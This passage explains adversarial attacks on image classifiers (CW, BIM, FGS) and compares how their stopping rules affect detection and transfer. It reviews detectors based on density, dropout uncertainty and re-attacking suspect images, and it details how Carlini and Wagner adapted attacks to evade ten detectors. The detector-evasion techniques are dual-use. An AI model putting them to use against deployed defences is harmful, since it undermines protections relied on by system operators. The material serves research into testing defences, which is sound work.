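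Pintor and colleagues give the MNIST budget for the distillation result as 0.5 in the main text but 0.3 in the appendix. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey picture, which gets a single label. The true accuracy under attack therefore can't be much above 10%, and a measured 95% would show that the attack had failed.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more recent defences and called all six evaluations unreliable. On each network, the attack failed on at least 2 of 10 images even with no limit on distortion, which is one of the signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Pintor's group didn't repair the attack for these six, so the test doesn't show whether the published accuracies were too high, or by how much.

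## How images at the decision boundary fare in detection and transfer

Some defenders try only to recognise and reject adversarial images, not to classify them correctly. How well this works depends partly on where the attack stops. A search for the smallest change ends just across the decision boundary, where the network barely misclassifies the image, whereas the basic iterative method (BIM) with a fixed number of steps can move the image far into the wrong class. Where the attack stops also affects transfer to a second network, because that network's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place.

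The two-pixel classifier from the worked comparison shows both effects. Its score $g$ is positive for the correct class, and its boundary is 0.5 away from the original image. Suppose a second classifier has the two weights swapped:

$$g' = 2.5 + 4\delta_1 + 3\delta_2$$

It gives the original image the same score, and its boundary is also 0.5 away, but in a slightly different direction.

| Image | $L_2$ distortion | $g$ | Distance back to the boundary | $g'$ |
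|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| CW descent, first success | 0.543 | −0.216 | 0.043 | −0.107 |
| CW descent, step 8 | 0.5005 | −0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.098 |
| CW minimum, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.7 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.86 |
| BIM, first success | 0.566 | −0.3 | 0.06 | −0.3 |
| FGS, or BIM run to the end | 0.707 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 |

The CW attack continued after its first success, which made the change to the image smaller but the misclassification more fragile. The CW image from step 8 is the least distorted of the altered images, but a change of 0.0005 restores its correct label, and it doesn't fool the second classifier. The image from step 6 is farther from the original but fools both classifiers.

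### BIM stopped at the boundary and BIM run to the end

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, tested a detector on two versions of BIM that differ only in when they stop. BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well beyond the point where the average image changes label.

The published code, *detecting adversarial samples*, produces both BIM-A and BIM-B in a single run of 50 steps, saving the image after each step. BIM-A is the first image that the network misclassifies, and BIM-B is the last image of the run. Both have the same starting point, step size and budget, so comparing them tests the stopping rule much more cleanly than comparing two different attacks.

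| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ($L_\infty$) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Mean $L_2$ distortion, BIM-A | 2.62 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Mean $L_2$ distortion, BIM-B | 5.37 | 2.14 | 6.56 |
| Detection score, BIM-A | 97.23% | 81.05% | 82.12% |
| Detection score, BIM-B | 82.06% | 95.41% | 99.91% |

Both versions reduced accuracy to the same level: 0% on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 0.57% on CIFAR-10. But the version that ran to the end produced twice as much distortion as the other on MNIST, more than four times as much on CIFAR-10 and eight times as much on SVHN.

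The step sizes help explain these ratios. On CIFAR-10, one step that moves every value by 0.005 has an $L_2$ length of about 0.28, so an average distortion of 0.48 means a typical image changed label at the first or second step. BIM-B then took almost 50 more steps. On MNIST, the average image needed at least nine steps, so stopping early saved less.

The detection score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. Guessing gives 50%. BIM-A was easier to detect than BIM-B on MNIST but harder on the other two datasets.

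The first of its two measurements is density. The last hidden layer of a network turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. If the network gives the image label $t$, the detector compares its features with those of the training images $X_t$ that have this label:

$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} e^{-\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A low total means the image doesn't resemble the training images of its supposed class. Feinman and colleagues tracked the density of a few MNIST digits during a BIM run. The density for the correct class fell while that for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed.

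The second measurement is uncertainty. The detector classifies the image 50 times with dropout, which switches off a random set of the network's units each time, and calculates how much the predicted probabilities vary. They should vary a lot for an image near the boundary, because a small disturbance to the network can change the image's label.

The table below gives the percentage of adversarial images with higher uncertainty, or lower density, than the originals they came from.

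| | MNIST, BIM-A | MNIST, BIM-B | CIFAR-10, BIM-A | CIFAR-10, BIM-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher uncertainty | 99.2 | 60.7 | 83.4 | 4.0 |
| Lower density | 98.0 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 98.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the network's predictions were more certain for 96% of the BIM-B images than for the unaltered photographs. Uncertainty could no longer be used to detect these images, but density could, because the long run had moved them to regions with few training images. On MNIST, running to the end weakened both signals. Stopping at the boundary therefore makes the prediction for an image uncertain, while continuing can make the prediction certain but the image unusual. Which is easier to detect depends on the data and the detector.

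The scores also depend on how Feinman and colleagues set up the test. Their legitimate images included some with random noise, scaled to match the attack's average distortion. The detector therefore had to tell BIM-A images from slightly noisy ones and BIM-B images from much noisier ones. The paper leaves it unclear whether they trained one detector on all the attacks or a separate one for each, but the published code trains a separate one for each. This could matter for BIM-B on CIFAR-10, because a detector trained only on those images could learn to treat unusually low uncertainty as a sign of an attack.

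In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) found that several measures of uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack only while the change to the image was beginning to affect the prediction. A measure of closeness to the predicted class worked better for detecting images that the network misclassified with high confidence. Tuna and colleagues used BIM-B in their experiments and say that attackers mostly prefer it because it produces more confident mistakes. Their best detector combined all the measures and reached an AUC of up to 99%.

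### Which CW attack did the detector face?

Feinman and colleagues also report detection scores for the CW attack of 97.94% on MNIST, 92.17% on CIFAR-10 and 92.82% on SVHN. These are close to the BIM-A score on MNIST and well above it on the other datasets. The CW images came from the $L_0$ version, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the scores don't necessarily mean that CW images are easier to detect than other images at the boundary.

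The CW images in the detection test had a mean $L_2$ distortion of 4.71 on MNIST and 2.70 on CIFAR-10, where even BIM-B needed only 2.14. In the original experiments, the $L_2$ version of CW needed 1.76 and 0.33 for random targets, although on different networks. The detection scores for CW are also within two percentage points of those for JSMA, the other attack in the test that changes few pixels. The scores are therefore weak evidence about how well the main CW attack can be detected.

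The description of the $L_0$ attack also differs from the original. It mentions one search followed by one removal of unimportant pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner's program repeats these two steps until the search fails. Feinman and colleagues don't give the value of $\kappa$, and it can't be determined from their published code, which raises an error when a user selects the CW attack.

### Attacking a suspect image again

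Because CW images are fragile, a defender can build a simple detector by running a CW attack on a suspect image and measuring how far the image has to move before its label changes. A very short distance suggests that someone has already attacked it. The defender needs a threshold for what counts as short, but not the original image.

Two earlier groups had tested this idea experimentally, one by measuring the change in pixels and the other by measuring the change in the network's probabilities. Rottmann and colleagues added a theory for the $L_2$ version of CW. They proved that, under certain conditions, a successful attack converges to a point $x^*$ on the decision boundary. They then proved that if the attacker stops when the image is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$, the defender's attack never goes farther than $3\varepsilon$ from $x^*$.

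The defender's attack therefore moves the image by at most $4\varepsilon$. As the attacker takes more steps, $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the distance the defender measures. An unaltered image keeps its original distance to the boundary, so with enough steps a threshold on this distance can perfectly separate attacked images from unaltered ones.

The central step of the proof concerns an image that has moved to between $2\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$ from $x^*$ without changing its label. The distance term pulls the image towards the starting point of the defender's attack. Since that point lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$, the angle between the direction to it and the direction to $x^*$ has a cosine of at least $1/6$, so the pull also brings the image closer to $x^*$. The classification term pushes the image towards the boundary, and because the network is linear within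 each region, this push also has a component towards $x^*$. With small enough steps, the image therefore stays within $3\varepsilon$ of $x^*$.

The theorem's proof requires the attacker's search to continue long after its first success and the defender's search to stop as soon as the label changes. It also assumes that the area around $x^*$ contains only linear regions that touch $x^*$, that the classification term has a slope in each of them, and that the defender uses a large enough trade-off constant.

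Rottmann and colleagues report a highest AUC of 99.73% in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In two-dimensional examples, the AUC stayed close to 100% even when they relaxed the theorem's assumptions one by one.

This argument applies only to attacks that minimise distance. FGS doesn't necessarily finish close to the boundary, and neither does BIM when it runs for a fixed number of steps. Rottmann and colleagues say that in the earlier experiments, which included FGS, strong attacks such as CW were usually detected much more reliably than weaker ones. They call an attack strong if it reliably fools the network with very small changes, so a strong attack can still be easier to detect.

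The two-pixel example gives the same order. The defender would measure 0.0005 for the CW image from step 8, 0.043 for the first CW success and 0.2 for FGS, compared with 0.5 for the original. The extra CW steps reduced the distortion by less than 8% but reduced the distance the defender uses to detect the attack by a factor of more than 80.

An attacker who expects this detector could raise $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. On the two-pixel classifier, $\kappa = 2.5$ would put the image as far beyond the boundary as the original is in front of it, so the defender would measure 0.5 for both images. The distortion would be 1.0, twice the minimum. On any linear classifier with two classes, setting $\kappa$ to the correct class's lead on the original image doubles the minimum distortion.

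This seems to be untested on real networks. The proof covers only $\kappa = 0$, because its classification term has a floor of zero. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Rottmann and colleagues describe using default parameters and varying the number of steps and the norm, but they don't list $\kappa$ among the changes. They also say they don't claim that the detector is impossible to bypass.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

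The best evidence on what an informed attacker can do comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers, though not detection by repeated attack. They first ran the $L_2$ version of CW without accounting for the detector, and then designed an attack against each detector that the first test had not defeated.

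The second column of the table gives the results for CW images made without knowledge of the detector. The last column gives the mean $L_2$ distortion before and after Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack. Principal components are patterns that add up to an image, ordered by how much they vary across the training data.

| Detector | Unadapted CW images | How they adapted the attack | Distortion |
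|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | 98.5% detected (MNIST) | attacked the retrained network | 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Second network on the pixels | 98% detected (MNIST) | added the detector as a class | 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Second network on hidden layers | 81% detected, 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | added the detector as a class | 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | detected on MNIST only | changed only the first components | not given |
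| Classifier using only the first components | not given | attacked it directly | lower than on an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | 62% detected, 37% false alarms (MNIST) | no need | unchanged |
| Statistical test on a set of images | not detected | no need | unchanged |
| Density | detected on MNIST only | added a density term | 2.05 to 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | averaged over random networks | 2.05 to 3.68 (MNIST) |
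| Blurring | 80% no longer misclassified | treated the blur as a layer | unchanged |

An attacker who knew about the detectors could evade all ten, although the density and dropout detectors raised the distortion on MNIST enough for people to begin to notice the changes. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten because the designers had not released their code. They found the detector on hidden layers hard to train, so its designers' own version may have fewer false alarms. That possible difference matters less for the adapted attacks, which also succeeded against detectors that had performed well in the first test.

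Most of the adaptations changed the loss and left $\kappa$ alone. For a separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier's logits $Z_F$ and the detector's output $Z_D$ into a single classifier with one extra class:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes} \\ (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for the class "adversarial"} \end{cases}$$

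If the detector's output is positive, meaning that it considers the image adversarial, the extra class in $G$ has the largest score. If the output is negative, one of the ordinary classes does. This assumes that the largest ordinary logit is positive. A CW attack on $G$ with an ordinary target class therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector. $G$ uses logits, as the original attack does, so that one trade-off constant works throughout the search.

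The density detector was one of the two that Feinman and colleagues had combined. Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to the objective:

$$\text{minimise } \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(-\log \hat{K}(x') - \eta,\; 0)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification term, and $\eta$ is the median of $-\log \hat{K}$ on the training set. The new penalty falls to zero once the image has a higher density than half of the training images. The attack had two stages. An ordinary CW attack first found an image that fooled the classifier, and a second search then moved that image until it also passed the detector.

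On CIFAR-10 the second stage was unnecessary. For 80% of the test images, the closest adversarial image had a higher density than the original, whereas Feinman and colleagues had reported a lower density for 92.4% of their CW images. Both measurements could be right, because the two groups used different networks and the $L_0$ images in the earlier test were much farther from the originals. Still, the disagreement shows that success against the $L_0$ version of CW is poor evidence about the $L_2$ version.

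A high AUC doesn't show how many attacks a detector would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate when 1% of legitimate images cause an alarm.

### Dropout and the need for a larger margin

Dropout uncertainty was the most effective detection method. It detected 95% of CW images on CIFAR-10 when the attack was not adapted to evade it. This makes sense if those images lie so close to the boundary that switching off some of the network's units often changes their label. BIM-A images had also shown high uncertainty.

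Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector by adding the uncertainty to the combined classifier $G$, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The uncertainty comes from probabilities instead of logits, so no single $c$ worked for the whole search.

They then took a different approach. They sampled several versions of the network, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and added up the CW classification terms for all of them:

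$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

The sum reaches its minimum only when every sampled network assigns the target label with the required margin. An image that meets this condition will probably meet it on most other random versions of the network too, so its uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed a distortion of 1.1, about five times as much as on the unprotected network, but people still couldn't see the change.

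The blurring detector shows why a better loss can be preferable to a larger $\kappa$. It replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square before classifying the image. Most CW images with $\kappa = 0$ lost their wrong label after blurring. Carlini and Wagner could preserve the wrong label by raising $\kappa$, but this tripled the distortion. When they instead treated the blur as the first layer of the network and attacked the whole system, the distortion didn't increase. A higher $\kappa$ moves the image deeper into the wrong class on the network under attack, which is not necessarily the best way past the detector.

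A larger $\kappa$ is more useful when the attacker doesn't know the detector's weights. To test the hidden-layer detector, Carlini and Wagner trained two versions on different halves of the data and attacked one of them. Images made with a low $\kappa$ evaded the other version 84% of the time. Raising $\kappa$ increased this to 98% and added 28% to the distortion. Against the dropout defense, a larger $\kappa$ raised the transfer rate on MNIST from 90% to 98% and added 15% to the distortion.

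### Confidence and transfer between networks

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of $\kappa$ on transfer in their original paper. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, then attacked the first with values of $\kappa$ from 0 to 40 and tested the resulting images on the second. The success rate rose roughly linearly until $\kappa$ reached 20, where it levelled off at nearly 100%.

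Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a second network trained by defensive distillation. The images transferred to this network as well, but the success rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. An attacker can therefore defeat distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. Distillation still had some effect on transfer, since an attack with $\kappa = 20$ would have succeeded less often against the distilled network than against an ordinary one.

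The original paper doesn't report the distortion at each value of $\kappa$, but Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors includes a similar test between two unprotected MNIST networks. In that test, 98% of the images transferred, with a mean $L_2$ distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for images that only had to fool the network under attack. Transfer therefore required about two and a half times as much distortion on MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner put the factor for CIFAR-10 at about four.

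A distortion of 5.1 is close to the 5.37 that Feinman and colleagues measured for BIM-B on MNIST. They used different networks and didn't test transfer, so the two attacks may not transfer equally well. But much of the CW attack's advantage in distance comes from stopping close to the boundary, and an attacker who needs transfer can't stop there.

FGS and BIM gain extra margin by using their whole budget, so the attacker can't choose the size of the margin beforehand, whereas CW lets the attacker set it through $\kappa$. A comparison of CW at $\kappa = 0$ with BIM at full budget therefore involves images with very different margins and distortions, and a higher transfer rate for BIM wouldn't show that its search method is better suited to transfer.

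In the two-pixel example, CW with $\kappa = 1$ and FGS with a budget of 0.5 can be compared more fairly, because they reach the same score on the first classifier with almost the same $L_2$ distortion. On the second classifier, CW reaches $-0.86$ and FGS reaches $-1$. FGS does slightly better because it uses only the signs of the weights, which are the same in both classifiers, while CW fits its direction to the exact weights of the first.

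At equal distortion, CW can also transfer better than FGS. Suppose many pixels have tiny weights whose signs differ between two networks. FGS would move each of these pixels by the full budget, and many of those moves would strengthen the correct class on the second network. CW would hardly move these pixels. Which attack transfers better therefore depends on what the two networks have in common.

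Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a defence by making high-confidence images on an undefended network and checking that they fail to transfer to the defended one. The test requires high confidence, since images with $\kappa = 0$ may fail on the defended network merely because its boundary lies slightly farther away or at a different angle. The CW image from step 8 failed in this way on the second two-pixel classifier, which has no defence.
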